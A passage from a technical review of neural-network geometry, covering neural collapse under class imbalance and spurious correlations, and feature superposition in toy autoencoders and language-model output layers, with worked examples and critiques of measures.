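| Length, large class | 0.87 | 1.47 | 0.51 |
| Length, small class | 0.87 | 1.04 | 0.78 |
| Cosine, two large classes | -0.333 (109.5°) | -0.459 (117°) | -0.195 (101°) |
| Cosine, two small classes | -0.333 (109.5°) | 0.079 (85°) | -0.649 (130°) |
| Cosine, large and small class | -0.333 (109.5°) | -0.382 (112°) | -0.266 (105°) |

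The classifier vectors and the class means deviate in opposite directions. The classifier vectors of the small classes are closer together than in a simplex, while their class means are farther apart. Large classes have longer classifier vectors but shorter means. A researcher who measured only the classifier vectors or only the class means would therefore misjudge how well the small classes are separated.

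The classifier vectors and class means are no longer aligned either. A large class's classifier vector has a cosine of 0.990 with its class mean, but for a small class the cosine is 0.924, an angle of 22.5 degrees. In a balanced network, this misalignment could suggest unfinished training or an effect of the optimizer, but here it is part of the optimum. A network that matched the SELI geometry perfectly would be 0.39 from the simplex for its classifier vectors and 0.47 for its class means, measured by the distance between normalized Gram matrices.

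### How regularization connects the two results

In the SELI geometry, the classifier vectors of small classes also get closer together as the imbalance ratio grows, but slowly. If half of the classes are small, those vectors are perpendicular at a ratio of 7, regardless of the number of classes. With ten classes, their cosine is 0.34 at a ratio of 100 and 0.67 at a ratio of 1,000, and it reaches 1 only in the limit of an infinite ratio. Fang and colleagues found that the vectors merge completely at finite ratios, a difference explained by the strength of regularization.

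For balanced classes, a stronger penalty changes only the overall scale of the simplex. Thrampoulidis and colleagues proved that with three or more classes of unequal size, the penalty also changes the shape, and the optimum matches the SELI geometry exactly only in the limit as the penalty goes to zero. They also proved that minority collapse cannot occur if the penalty strength is below 1/(2N), where N is the total number of examples and the loss is averaged over them. For example, if five classes have one example each and five larger classes are equal in size, this bound rules out collapse at a penalty strength of 0.001 when each larger class has fewer than 99 examples, and at 0.01 when each has fewer than 9.

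The mechanism is easiest to see with squared error, because *The Exploration of Neural Collapse under Imbalanced Data* (Liu, 2024) derives explicit solutions for that case. If the bias is free, the optimum again comes from the singular values of a centered label matrix, but the centering takes class frequencies into account. Regularization subtracts N√(λμ) from every singular value and sets negative results to zero, where N is the number of examples and λ and μ are the penalty strengths on the features and the classifier vectors. For the dataset of 22 examples, the singular values are 3.16, 1.35 and 1, and the last one belongs to the contrast between the two small classes. With both penalties at 0.05, the subtraction is 1.1, which leaves 2.06, 0.25 and 0. The two small classes therefore have identical classifier vectors.

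Cross-entropy has no such formula, but weight decay again penalizes the sum of the singular values. The contrasts between small classes have the smallest singular values, so they disappear first as weight decay increases. The SELI geometry is therefore optimal under weak regularization, and minority collapse is optimal under strong regularization. The experiments of Fang and colleagues are consistent with this account. According to Thrampoulidis and colleagues' summary, minority collapse required an imbalance ratio above 1,000 at a weight decay of 0.0005 but only about 100 at 0.005.

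Liu proved that with squared error and no bias term, the classifier vectors are perpendicular, and a class's vector shrinks to zero if the class has at most N²λμ examples, where N is the total number of examples and λ and μ are the two penalties. With 1,000 examples and both penalties at 0.005, the threshold is 25 examples. When all classes are the same size, this reduces to Tirer and Bruna's condition for all the vectors to be zero.

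The layer-peeled model and the SELI theorem also treat features differently. In the SELI theorem, every example's feature adds to the penalty, while the layer-peeled model counts each class equally toward its limit on feature norms. As the layer-peeled model's limits loosen at a fixed ratio, the class weights in the loss matter less, and the optimum should approach the simplex instead of the SELI geometry. Neither treatment matches real weight decay exactly, so experiments are needed to determine which better describes trained networks.

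### How closely trained networks matched

Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with five large and five small classes at ratios of 1, 5, 10 and 100. Every training set had 25,250 images, so only the imbalance varied. They trained for 350 epochs with stochastic gradient descent, well past the point where the networks fitted the training data, and compared the normalized Gram matrices with both predictions.

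In every setting, the distance to the SELI geometry fell during training, and the networks matched it consistently better than they matched the simplex. The match was better for classifier vectors than for class means, and better for lengths than for angles. Convergence was clearly slower at an imbalance ratio of 100. The remaining error in the class means came mainly from the small classes.

Part of this error could come from weight decay, since the SELI geometry assumes almost none. To check, the researchers computed the optimum for a range of penalty strengths and compared each optimum with the geometry of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 at an imbalance ratio of 10. The plain SELI geometry was the closest match for the classifier vectors and nearly the closest for the class means. The researchers caution that nobody knows which penalty strength in the simplified model corresponds to a given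 weight decay in a real network.

Slow convergence is another likely cause. In experiments that optimized free features directly, without a network or weight decay, the vectors were still approaching the SELI geometry after 100,000 epochs, and convergence was slower at higher imbalance ratios. Nobody has proved that gradient descent always reaches this geometry. A network trained on highly imbalanced data may therefore be far from the simplex because the simplex is not its optimum, and some way from the SELI geometry because its training is unfinished.

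The fit is also a poor guide to accuracy on new images. At a ratio of 100, the ResNet fitted the CIFAR-10 training data by epoch 120 but misclassified 98% of the test images from small classes, compared with 10% of those from large classes.

### Spurious correlations

Training data can also be unbalanced within classes. If nearly all photographs of one animal have a snowy background, a network can learn to recognize the snow. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem with Corrupted CIFAR-10, a dataset in which the type of image corruption, such as noise or blur, usually indicates the class. In the main test, 5% of the training images broke this pattern.

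On ordinary CIFAR-10, the measures of within-class spread, distance from the simplex and alignment all converged toward zero. On the biased version, they fell quickly for about 60 epochs as the network learned the images that followed the pattern, then stalled. The loss on the images that broke the pattern eventually reached zero too, but the measures had still not converged when training ended after 500 epochs, and accuracy on unbiased test images was only 39%.

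Unlike unequal class sizes, a spurious attribute doesn't move the optimum in the unconstrained features model. That optimum depends only on the labels, and for balanced labels it is still a simplex, so this gap probably arose because training failed to reach it. Wang, Sun and colleagues argue that the early arrangement, based on corruptions, is stable and that the exceptions are too few to undo it. The early phase resembles the grouping by color and shape in the artificial languages of Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis. That grouping largely faded with longer training, and the experiment on biased images doesn't rule out that its gap would eventually close too.

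The angles between class means may not reveal this problem. Suppose a ten-class network relied entirely on the corruption and placed every image at the simplex corner associated with its corruption. Then 95% of each class would be at the correct corner. If the remaining 5% were spread evenly over the other nine corners, the class means would be 6% shorter, but the angles between them would still be exactly those of a simplex. Only the spread within classes would show the problem, with a ratio of within-class to between-class variance of about 0.12. It is more informative to measure the examples that break a suspected pattern separately from the rest, as Wang, Sun and colleagues did.

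One remedy for shortcut learning is to assign each attribute, such as each type of corruption, a fixed vector from a simplex before training. During training, the classifier receives this vector along with the learned features, so encoding the attribute in the features adds little. For test images, a vector of zeros replaces the attribute vector.

With 5% exceptions, accuracy on Corrupted CIFAR-10 rose from 39.5% to 65.3%, compared with 62.4% for the best of six earlier methods. On face photographs in which gender was the misleading attribute, it rose from 78.9% to 94.0%. The collapse measures also converged much better. On colored digits with 1% exceptions, however, the method was 1.4 points behind the best alternative. It also requires knowing the misleading attribute of every training image.

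### Using the deviation to correct training

One remedy for unequal class sizes is to repeat examples from the small classes. Fang and colleagues proved that in the layer-peeled model, the angles between class vectors become equal again when each of these examples is repeated as many times as the ratio of large to small class sizes. In their networks, more repetition widened the angles between the small classes' vectors. On FashionMNIST at a ratio of 1,000, accuracy on the small classes rose from 20.3% to 57.2% for a VGG11 with five large classes, but only from 5.5% to 8.1% for a ResNet18 with seven. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they report the best test accuracy among four repetition rates. The best rate was never 1,000, which would restore the simplex in theory.

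A more direct approach fixes the classifier vectors as a simplex before training, so training only has to move the features. According to Wang, Sun and colleagues, other researchers have used this approach for imbalanced classes, labeling the parts of an image, and training across separate devices.

The most recent of these proposals uses differences in loss between classes as the signal. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*, start from the fact that in a fully collapsed network with a simplex, every class has the same average loss. If the losses stay unequal, the network cannot be converging to that arrangement. Their method therefore recalculates a weight for each class in every training batch:

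weight = (L̄·L + α·w₀) / (L² + α),

where L is the class's average loss, L̄ is the mean of these losses over the classes, w₀ is a starting weight, usually 1, and α controls how strongly the result stays near w₀. A second factor raises the weight of classes that appear in few batches.

They tested the method with a ResNet-32 on versions of CIFAR-100 in which class sizes decline gradually. The table gives the accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

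| Largest class divided by smallest | Cross-entropy | Best of seven other reweighting methods | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45.5 | 50.2 | 52.6 |
| 100 | 41.6 | 45.4 | 47.9 |
| 200 | 36.8 | 40.6 | 43.1 |

Wang, Tong and colleagues also report that the collapse measures moved closer to their ideal values. The gains of about 2.5 points over the best alternative are consistent, but the explanation for them is less convincing, because equal losses are necessary for a simplex but not sufficient. In the SELI geometry, every example has the same margin, and therefore the same loss, at any imbalance ratio. A network could equalize its losses perfectly and still have classifier vectors for small classes that are much closer together than in a simplex.

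The formula gives less weight to classes with higher losses. If L̄, α and w₀ are all 1, a class with a loss of 2 gets a weight of 0.6, while a class with a loss of 0.5 gets 1.2. The formula therefore equalizes the weighted losses instead of the losses themselves. Small classes usually have higher losses, so the second factor probably provides most of their extra weight.

### Testing whether the data caused the gap

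One way to test whether class sizes explain a gap is to compute both SELI Gram matrices from the actual class counts and compare them with the measured ones. The test uses class means from the whole training set, because noise in a subsample lengthens the means of small classes, as the SELI geometry also does. It centers the class means on their own average. It also centers the classifier vectors, because they sum to zero in the SELI geometry.

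The theorem covers only two class sizes, but its proof also works for other sizes if every predicted cosine between two class means is negative, as in the example with four classes. If some are positive, finding the optimum requires solving the convex problem numerically.

The next step is to measure the distance from each normalized Gram matrix to both predictions. The table shows how far a network with ten classes, half of them small, would be from the simplex if it matched the SELI geometry exactly.

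| Imbalance ratio | Classifier vectors | Class means |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

If the measured distances to the simplex are large and the distances to the SELI geometry are much smaller, the class sizes account for most of the deviation from the simplex. If both distances are large and the classifier vectors of the small classes nearly coincide, the cause may be minority collapse. Retraining with weaker weight decay tests this, because under minority collapse it should separate the vectors and reduce the training error on the small classes.

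A better fit to the SELI geometry could still be a coincidence, so it helps to check whether the deviations follow class frequency. Larger classes should have longer classifier vectors and shorter means, and the smallest classes should have the highest cosines between their classifier vectors. A permutation test reassigns the class sizes to the classes at random, recomputes the prediction and counts how often it fits as well as the prediction from the true class sizes. With five large and five small classes there are 252 possible assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.4%. With two of each there are only six, which is too few for a meaningful test.

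Retraining on equal class sizes with the same total number of examples gives the most direct evidence. A deviation caused by class frequency should mostly disappear. If it remains, the cause may be an attribute that is unevenly distributed within the classes, which can be tested by comparing the examples that fit the suspected pattern with those that break it. If the exceptions lie far from their class mean and close to the class that their attribute suggests, the network is relying on a shortcut.

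## Feature directions in small models of superposition

Researchers have to estimate the feature directions inside a language model, so an apparent gap from an ideal arrangement may only reflect poor estimates. Small artificial models avoid this problem because the researcher chooses the features and how often each is active, and each feature's direction is a column of the weight matrix. The researcher can also easily calculate the loss of any other arrangement.

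### A model that compresses sparse features

Elhage and colleagues introduced the standard model of this kind. Its input x is a list of n feature strengths. Each strength is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W with d rows and n columns, where d is smaller than n, compresses the list to d numbers. The columns of W are the feature directions, and the compressed vector is Wx. To recover the strengths, the model takes the inner product of Wx with every feature direction, adds a bias b and applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

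reconstruction = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction, with each feature's error multiplied by a number called its importance.

Without the ReLU, the best strategy for a model with d dimensions is to give the d most important features perpendicular directions and drop the rest. Adding the ReLU makes the result depend on how sparse the features are. When Elhage and colleagues compressed five features into two dimensions, the model kept only two if the features were usually active, but stored all five if they were rarely active.

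Two features in one dimension show why rarity matters. Assume each feature is either 0 or 1 and is independently active with probability p. If the model stores one feature and always outputs 0 for the other, the expected squared error is p. The model can instead store both features, using the directions 1 and -1. When only the first feature is active, the values before the ReLU are 1 and -1, and the ReLU changes the second to the correct value, 0. The model fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and both outputs are 0. The expected error is then 2p², which is less than p whenever p is between 0 and 1/2. For features that are active 5% of the time, the error is 0.005 instead of 0.05.

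*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* uses the same example to show how much the ReLU matters. Without it, a linear readout of the opposite pair explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

### Feature dimensionality

To describe how features share space, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of feature i as

D = ‖w‖² / Σ (ŵ·wⱼ)²,

where w is the feature's direction, ŵ is the same vector scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all n features, including feature i itself. If all the vectors have length 1, D is 1 divided by the sum of the squared cosines, and the feature's cosine with itself contributes 1 to that sum.

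| Arrangement | Squared cosines with the other vectors | Sum including itself | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 2 × 0.25 | 1.5 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 3 × 0.111 | 1.333 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 | 2.5 | 2/5 |

These feature dimensionalities (D) equal the number of dimensions divided by the number of features that share them. This holds for any tight frame of unit vectors, so identifying a shape requires the Gram matrix as well as D. For example, four vectors at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees have D = 1/2, the same as a pair of opposite vectors, although no two of the four are opposite.

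### The shapes that training found

In their main experiment on geometry, Elhage and colleagues compressed 400 equally important features into 30 dimensions and varied the sparsity. The average number of dimensions per stored feature plateaued at 1 and at 1/2. At 1/2, the model stored about 60 features as 30 opposite pairs and ignored the rest. The dimensionalities of individual features clustered near 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8, with 0 for features the model had dropped. The value 3/8 corresponds to the eight corners of a square antiprism, a three-dimensional shape made by turning one face of a cube by 45 degrees.

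Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, the problem of arranging n equal charges on a sphere so that their electrical energy is as low as possible. If only one feature is active, all stored vectors have length 1, and the biases are zero, then the interference part of the loss is proportional to the sum of the squares of the positive cosines between vectors. Training then spreads points over a sphere, as in the Thomson problem, but two points repel each other only when the angle between their vectors is less than 90 degrees.

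The solution for five charges is a triangle plus a pair of opposite points on the line perpendicular to it. Each point in the triangle has dimensionality 2/3 and each point in the pair has 1/2, for an average of 3/5. The trained features clustered at 2/3 and 1/2 rather than at 3/5. Elhage and colleagues suggest that such perpendicular groups tend to form because features in different groups cannot interfere.

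Mathematicians have proved the solutions to the Thomson problem for every number of charges up to eight. *On the Seven-particle Clusters of Lennard-Jones and Thomson* (2026) proved that the best arrangement of seven charges is a pentagon plus two opposite points on the axis perpendicular to it. Kryvonos, Liehr and Taylor (2026), in *Energy minimization for eight points on the sphere*, proved that the best arrangement of eight charges is a square antiprism, and checked the proof by computer. They also showed that the antiprism's height depends on the law of repulsion, and that under some other smooth laws no square antiprism is optimal. The Thomson solutions are therefore only a guide to the toy model, which has a different law of repulsion: when a single feature is active, vectors more than 90 degrees apart do not repel each other.

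This lack of repulsion lets different arrangements tie. For up to 2d features, any arrangement without positive cosines has zero interference when one feature is active, so the choice between them depends on inputs with two active features. As with classifiers of this size, the candidates include n − d perpendicular blocks, each a simplex such as a pair, a triangle or a tetrahedron. The table gives the squared error summed over all pairs of features in a block, assuming unit lengths and no bias.

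| Block | Error if both strengths are 1 | Average error if strengths vary evenly from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2.00 | 0.333 |
| Triangle | 1.50 | 0.375 |
| Tetrahedron | 1.33 | 0.370 |

Larger blocks are better if active features always have the same strength. If strengths vary, as in Elhage and colleagues' data, the opposite pair is best, because the loss from cancellation cannot exceed the feature's own strength. This may help explain why pairs were so common. However, the differences in the last column are small, and adjusting the lengths and biases could change the order.

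### Why the Welch bound misjudges these solutions

The trained model's 30 opposite pairs in 30 dimensions have a coherence of 1, nearly eight times the Welch bound of 0.130. Coherence overstates how much these features interfere in the model, because the ReLU removes the interference within a pair unless both features are active.

The four vectors with the lowest coherence in a plane lie along lines 45 degrees apart, and they can give false readings even when only one feature is active. Whichever of these vectors we reverse, at least one pair has a cosine of +0.707. When one feature of that pair is active at strength 1, the model without a bias outputs 0.71 for the other. Two perpendicular pairs of opposite vectors avoid this error. A negative bias could suppress the false reading, but it would also weaken the true ones.

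Low coherence becomes more valuable as more features are active together. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, studied features that are either 0 or 1 and asked when the model identifies exactly which ones are active. They derived a precise condition for this to work for every set of up to k active features:

1. An inactive feature must stay off. Its reading can be as high as the sum of its k largest positive overlaps, so the threshold set by the bias must be at least that high.
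2. An active feature must stay on. With k-1 others active, its reading can fall to its own squared length minus the sizes of its k-1 most negative overlaps. This must exceed the threshold.
3. A suitable bias therefore exists if and only if, for every feature, the k largest positive overlaps and the sizes of the k-1 most negative ones add up to less than its squared length.

This sum includes k positive overlaps but only k-1 negative ones, so the sign of the overlaps matters most when k is small. For example, 50 features in 25 dimensions can be arranged as 25 opposite pairs. This works for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because the two features in a pair cancel when both are active. An equiangular tight frame of the same size has a coherence of 1/7, so the condition becomes (2k-1)/7 < 1, and the frame works for every set of up to three features.

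This guarantee concerns the worst case. If three of the 50 features are active at random, only 6% of the possible sets contain an opposite pair. In the other sets, the paired arrangement recovers every strength exactly, while overlaps in the equiangular frame disturb the readings. The paired arrangement can therefore have a lower average loss, even though the frame has the better guarantee.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues also proved that a model whose directions form a nearly tight frame with low coherence very probably identifies all the active features, if these are chosen at random and their expected number is below roughly d/log n. In the worst case, the limit for equiangular frames with many more features than dimensions is only about √d active features. These theorems show what a well-chosen matrix and bias can do, but not that training on squared error finds them. The random result also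 doesn't apply to opposite pairs, because their coherence is too high.

With a different activation function, the absolute size of overlaps can again be the right standard. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) replaced the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube. A cube shrinks small readings but keeps negative ones negative, so opposite vectors interfere as much as identical ones. For extremely rare features, they proved that the best arrangement reduces the loss by an amount that grows like d³, compared with d for perpendicular features. Their construction has a coherence within a constant factor of the Welch bound, while random vectors would not come that close. The proof assumes equally important features, strengths that are symmetric around zero, no bias and more than d³ features.

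### What the spectrum of the frame operator adds

Perpendicular blocks in a set of vectors can be hard to see from pairwise cosines, especially if the features are in no particular order. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the frame operator F = WWᵀ, a d-by-d matrix that has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the Gram matrix but doesn't change when the features are reordered. For a triangle in a plane and an opposite pair on the perpendicular axis, F has the eigenvalue 3/2 in the plane and 2 on the axis. The dimensionality of each feature is its squared length divided by its eigenvalue, which is 2/3 for features in the triangle and 1/2 for those in the pair.

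Their main theorem starts from an upper limit on the sum of all the dimensionalities.

1. The dimensionality of a feature with direction w equals ‖w‖⁴/(wᵀFw).
2. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most wᵀF⁺w, where F⁺ is the pseudoinverse of F.
3. Adding up wᵀF⁺w over all features gives the rank of W, which is at most d.
4. The sum of the dimensionalities reaches the rank only if every nonzero direction is an eigenvector of F.

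At the limit, features with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, and features with the same eigenvalue form a tight frame in the space they span. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* credits the limit and the division into tight frames to earlier work by Scherlis and colleagues.

The theorem assumes that trained models reach the limit. Ivanov and colleagues support this assumption with 3,200 training runs that compressed 1,024 features to between 16 and 512 dimensions. The dimensionalities added up to approximately d, with slight shortfalls when the features were very sparse. Nobody has proved that training must reach the limit, and coming close does not guarantee the theorem's exact conclusion. For example, the antiprism that solves the problem of eight charges reaches 99.8% of the limit, but each of its vectors has 69% of its squared length in one eigenspace and 31% in another.

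Even at the limit, arrangements that differ in important ways can have the same frame operator F. For thirty opposite pairs in 30 dimensions, every eigenvalue of F is 2, so the theorem shows only that the 60 vectors form a tight frame, not why they are in pairs. Reversing a vector also leaves F unchanged, although it can turn a harmless negative overlap into a harmful positive one. Ivanov and colleagues therefore return to the eigenspaces of the Gram matrix to identify particular shapes. The spectrum is best at showing how features divide up the space, while the signs of the cosines show how much of the overlap the ReLU can filter out.

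### Many active features and the number to compare

The neat shapes come from models in which few features are active at once. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same model with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active in each input. In narrow models, some features had directions of similar length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, even though all the features had identical statistics. As the width d increased, the model stored more features, until it stored them all at a critical width.

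Their theory treats the interference from many active features as random noise and assumes that the mean squared overlap is the lowest the Welch bound allows. It predicts that the critical width grows in proportion to k log(n/k), where k is the average number of active features. For n = 10,000, doubling k from 50 to 100 would raise the critical width by about 74%. Above the critical width, the loss falls roughly as 1/d, which agrees with the scaling study by Liu, Liu and Gore. Trained models followed these predictions closely, but the theory is an approximation and does not prove that the vectors are optimal. Because the interference comes from many small overlaps added together, the root-mean-square overlap is a more natural benchmark than the largest overlap between any two vectors.

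The benchmark should also count only the features that the model stores. Guo and colleagues estimate that number as (Σs²)²/Σs⁴, where s is the length of each feature's direction. The estimate equals r if r vectors have the same length and the rest are zero. In Elhage and colleagues' model with 30 pairs, r is 60. The root-mean-square cosine of the pairs is 0.130, exactly the Welch bound for 60 features. Using all 400 features would raise the bound to 0.176, and the model would appear to beat a theoretical limit.

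### Unequal features

The optimal arrangement changes when features differ in importance or frequency, as it does in classifiers when classes differ in size. Elhage and colleagues used 20 features, each less important than the one before. As they made all the features sparser, the less important ones began to share dimensions first.

"Toy Models of Superposition" varies how often one feature is active in a model that represents five features in two dimensions. When every feature was active 5% of the time, their directions formed a regular pentagon. Making one feature more frequent pushed its neighbors away, and making it rarer drew them closer. When it became rare enough, the model stopped representing it, and the other four formed two pairs of opposite directions. The losses of the two arrangements cross at that point, so the optimum jumps instead of changing gradually.

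A stretched pentagon therefore does not necessarily mean that a model was poorly trained, but even these tiny models can miss their optimum. Gradient descent was so unreliable in two dimensions that Elhage and colleagues trained each model several times and kept the result with the lowest loss. Comparing losses across runs is a better test of whether a model reached its optimum than comparing its geometry with a regular polygon.

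Guo and colleagues found a similar effect of frequency with 10,000 features. More frequent features had longer directions, and narrow models tended to leave out the rarest ones. The more uneven the frequencies, the wider a model had to be to store every feature.

### Correlated features and useful interference

Overlap can be useful if features tend to occur together, unlike in the cases so far, where it was harmful or at best harmless. Suppose two features are always active at the same strength a, and the model gives both the same direction in one dimension, with length 0.707. Each feature then contributes a/2 to its own reading and a/2 to the other's, so both readings add up to a. The reconstruction is perfect even though the cosine is 1, the worst value by both the signed and the absolute standard.

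Elhage and colleagues had already found that correlation affects the geometry. In their models, correlated features took perpendicular directions if there was room and otherwise lay side by side, while features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied the effect using the correlations in real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words. Each input records which of these words appear in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. They trained the ReLU model on about 1.6 million such inputs.

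A simpler experiment used 12 artificial features whose correlations form a cycle, like those of months. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU model arranged the features in a circle, as a linear model does. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions. With 12, all the features were perpendicular to each other. The optimal arrangement for the same data can therefore vary greatly with the number of dimensions.

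Weight decay favors arranging features in a circle because the vectors can be shorter. Using a ReLU to filter interference among n features requires vectors of length close to 1, so their squared lengths sum to about n. A linear reconstruction from the d strongest patterns in the data needs a sum of only d. For 12 features in a two-dimensional circle, each squared length is 1/6, so the total is 2 instead of 12. Neighboring vectors in this circle have a cosine of 0.87, which would be a serious error by a least-overlap benchmark.

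The models of real text showed similar structures. With 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned with weight decay. This evidence comes from two-dimensional maps, which can distort distances. The result for the months is more precise. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, their directions formed a circle in calendar order, and a linear readout explained 98% of the variance in whether each month was present. Words such as "Christmas" pointed toward the months in which they are common.

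To test whether an overlap is useful, Prieto and colleagues compared how well the model reconstructed a word on its own and in context. The model could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, related words supplied the missing signal, and the reconstruction was better than for the isolated word in 81% of the validation passages that mentioned the band. When related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed most of the false signal. The same feature can therefore benefit from both interference and filtering.

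Each mechanism's contribution varies between words. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear readout recovered the 522 most frequent words to a chosen standard, while another 4,073 needed the ReLU. Prieto and colleagues do not have a complete theory of when each mechanism dominates, and their model is much simpler than a language model.

A circle can also form without any correlation between features. In modular addition, each pair of numbers appears only once, so no two numbers occur together more often than others. Prieto and colleagues argue that a network doing this task stores the sine and cosine of an angle because the calculation uses them. Accuracy was still 94% when they kept only the directions that encode these values, and it fell to 3% when they removed those directions. A table of how often features occur together helps distinguish this kind of circle from the circle of months,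 which matches how often the months occur together in text.

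## Token vectors and feature dictionaries in large models

In large models, researchers compare optimal arrangements with either token vectors or the directions in a feature dictionary, which they extract from the network's activations. Random vectors have almost the lowest possible average overlap at this scale, so a result near the Welch bound means little unless random vectors would give a different result.

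### Class means in small language models

An early test, *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), used models that are tiny by today's standards. Wu and Papyan trained 230 transformers with 3.4 million to 205 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by larger language models. The last layer had 64 to 1,024 dimensions, and the text contained 29,233 different tokens. A token's class mean is the average of the last-layer vectors at all positions where that token comes next.

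This setting meets none of the conditions for a simplex. It has far more classes than dimensions. Tokens average 16,000 examples each, with a standard deviation twice as large, so the classes are unbalanced. Over half of the training sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows only three quarters of the time, so the same context has more than one correct answer. The models also went through the data at most ten times.

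| Property | What Wu and Papyan measured | Change with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Spread within classes | Variance relative to distances between class means | Fell, more with width than with depth |
| Equal lengths | Relative variation of the log lengths | Fell |
| Equal angles | Relative variation of the cosines | Rose |
| Uniform spread on a sphere | Relative variation of the log distances | Fell consistently |
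| Alignment with classifier vectors | Average cosine | No consistent change |
| Evenness of that alignment | Relative variation of the cosine | Fell with width |
| Nearest-mean rule | Share of predictions that agree with it | Generally rose |

Wu and Papyan found that in larger models, the average cosine between class means fell to about 0.001, but the relative variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) rose. They suggested that overlap was concentrating in certain pairs. Because of this, and because equal angles are impossible for so many classes, they replaced the simplex with a benchmark from earlier theoretical work, uniform spread over a sphere. To measure it, they scaled the class means to length 1, took the logarithm of the inverse distance for each pair, and calculated the relative variation of these values.

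A simpler explanation for both trends could be that relative variation, the standard deviation divided by the average, becomes very large when the average is close to zero. Suppose widening a model from 64 to 1,024 dimensions lowers the average cosine from 0.01 to 0.001 and the standard deviation from 0.125 to 0.031. Typical overlaps would shrink to a quarter of their size, but relative variation would rise from 12.5 to 31.

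The improvement in uniformity has the opposite problem, because random vectors would show it too. Two unit vectors with a small cosine c have a log inverse distance of about -0.347 + c/2. For random vectors, the standard deviation of c is 1/√d, so the relative variation in log inverse distance is about 1.44/√d. This falls from 0.18 in 64 dimensions to 0.045 in 1,024 without any training. Random vectors are spread uniformly over the sphere, so this benchmark cannot distinguish a careful arrangement from a random one. Improvement with longer training at a fixed width, which Wu and Papyan also observed, is better evidence. Softmax codes would be a stricter benchmark, but their theory requires vectors of fixed length.

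The measure of spread within classes also depends on scale. Wu and Papyan started from the pairwise measure that Li and colleagues describe, but divided by the squared distance between the class means a second time to give more weight to classes that are hard to separate. Doubling every vector therefore cuts their measure to a quarter. The class means got longer in wider models and with more training, which must account for some of the reported fall in the measure. The measure of how equal the lengths are has a similar flaw, because it divides by the average log length, which rises as the vectors get longer.

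The poor alignment with the classifier vectors is unsurprising, since the SELI geometry predicts some misalignment when classes differ in size. The comparison also used uncentered classifier vectors, so a shift common to all of them could have lowered the cosines.

### Output matrices and the 1/d trend

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* examined much larger language models and measured their classifier vectors directly. Liu, Liu and Gore began with the ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues, using 10 to 100 dimensions and 1,000 features, some more frequent than others. In the runs with strong superposition, they replaced weight decay with a term that pulls every vector toward length 1, so that the model stores all the features.

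The more frequent features ended up with vectors longer than 1. When the model had enough features, there were roughly d²/2 of these vectors, close to the largest possible size of an equiangular tight frame in d dimensions. Their mean squared cosine was close to the squared Welch bound, but this is weaker evidence of an optimal arrangement than it seems, because random vectors also come close. For 800 vectors in 40 dimensions, the squared bound is 0.0238, and the expected mean squared cosine of random vectors is 0.0250, about 5% higher.

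The variance of the absolute cosines is a better test, because it is zero for an equiangular tight frame and about 0.36/d for random vectors. In most of the toy models, the variance among the long vectors was much smaller than for random vectors, especially if the features had similar frequencies, so training had made the overlaps more equal than random placement would. When frequencies were very unequal, the variance could exceed the random value, which Liu, Liu and Gore attribute to frequent features taking up more room. The finding of smaller variance excludes the rarer features, whose vectors were shorter than 1 and whose mean squared cosines were all above 1/d.

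They also analyzed the output matrices of real language models from four open families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from 70 million to 72 billion weights. They scaled each row to length 1 and calculated the cosines between all pairs of rows. The mean squared cosine fell roughly as 1/d, although the data were too noisy to fit a line.

Random vectors have an expected squared cosine of exactly 1/d, so the 1/d trend doesn't show that training improved the arrangement. Closeness to the optimum depends on the size of the overlaps at each width, and models with 20 times the random value at every width would follow the same trend. Liu, Liu and Gore compared the variance with that of random vectors only in the toy model, so this stronger evidence doesn't extend to the language models. They also didn't center the rows, so a shift shared by all of them could have raised the overlaps.

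The exponent of 0.91 comes from a separate analysis that doesn't use the angles. The researchers measured the loss of each model on four collections of text and fitted it with a constant plus a term proportional to 1/dᵃ. The constant could differ for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection, but a had to be the same for all. The best fit was a = 0.91 ± 0.04. They derived an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results for another family, Chinchilla.

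Their argument that overlap causes this loss has four steps.

1. Suppose the last-layer vector points exactly along the classifier vector of the correct token and has length 1.
2. Each wrong token then adds a term to the loss that grows exponentially with its overlap with the correct token.
3. If the overlaps are small, each exponential is approximately a constant, plus a term proportional to the overlap, plus a term proportional to its square.
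4. If the overlaps add up to an amount that doesn't depend on d, only the squares change with the width. Their average falls as 1/d, so this part of the loss does too.

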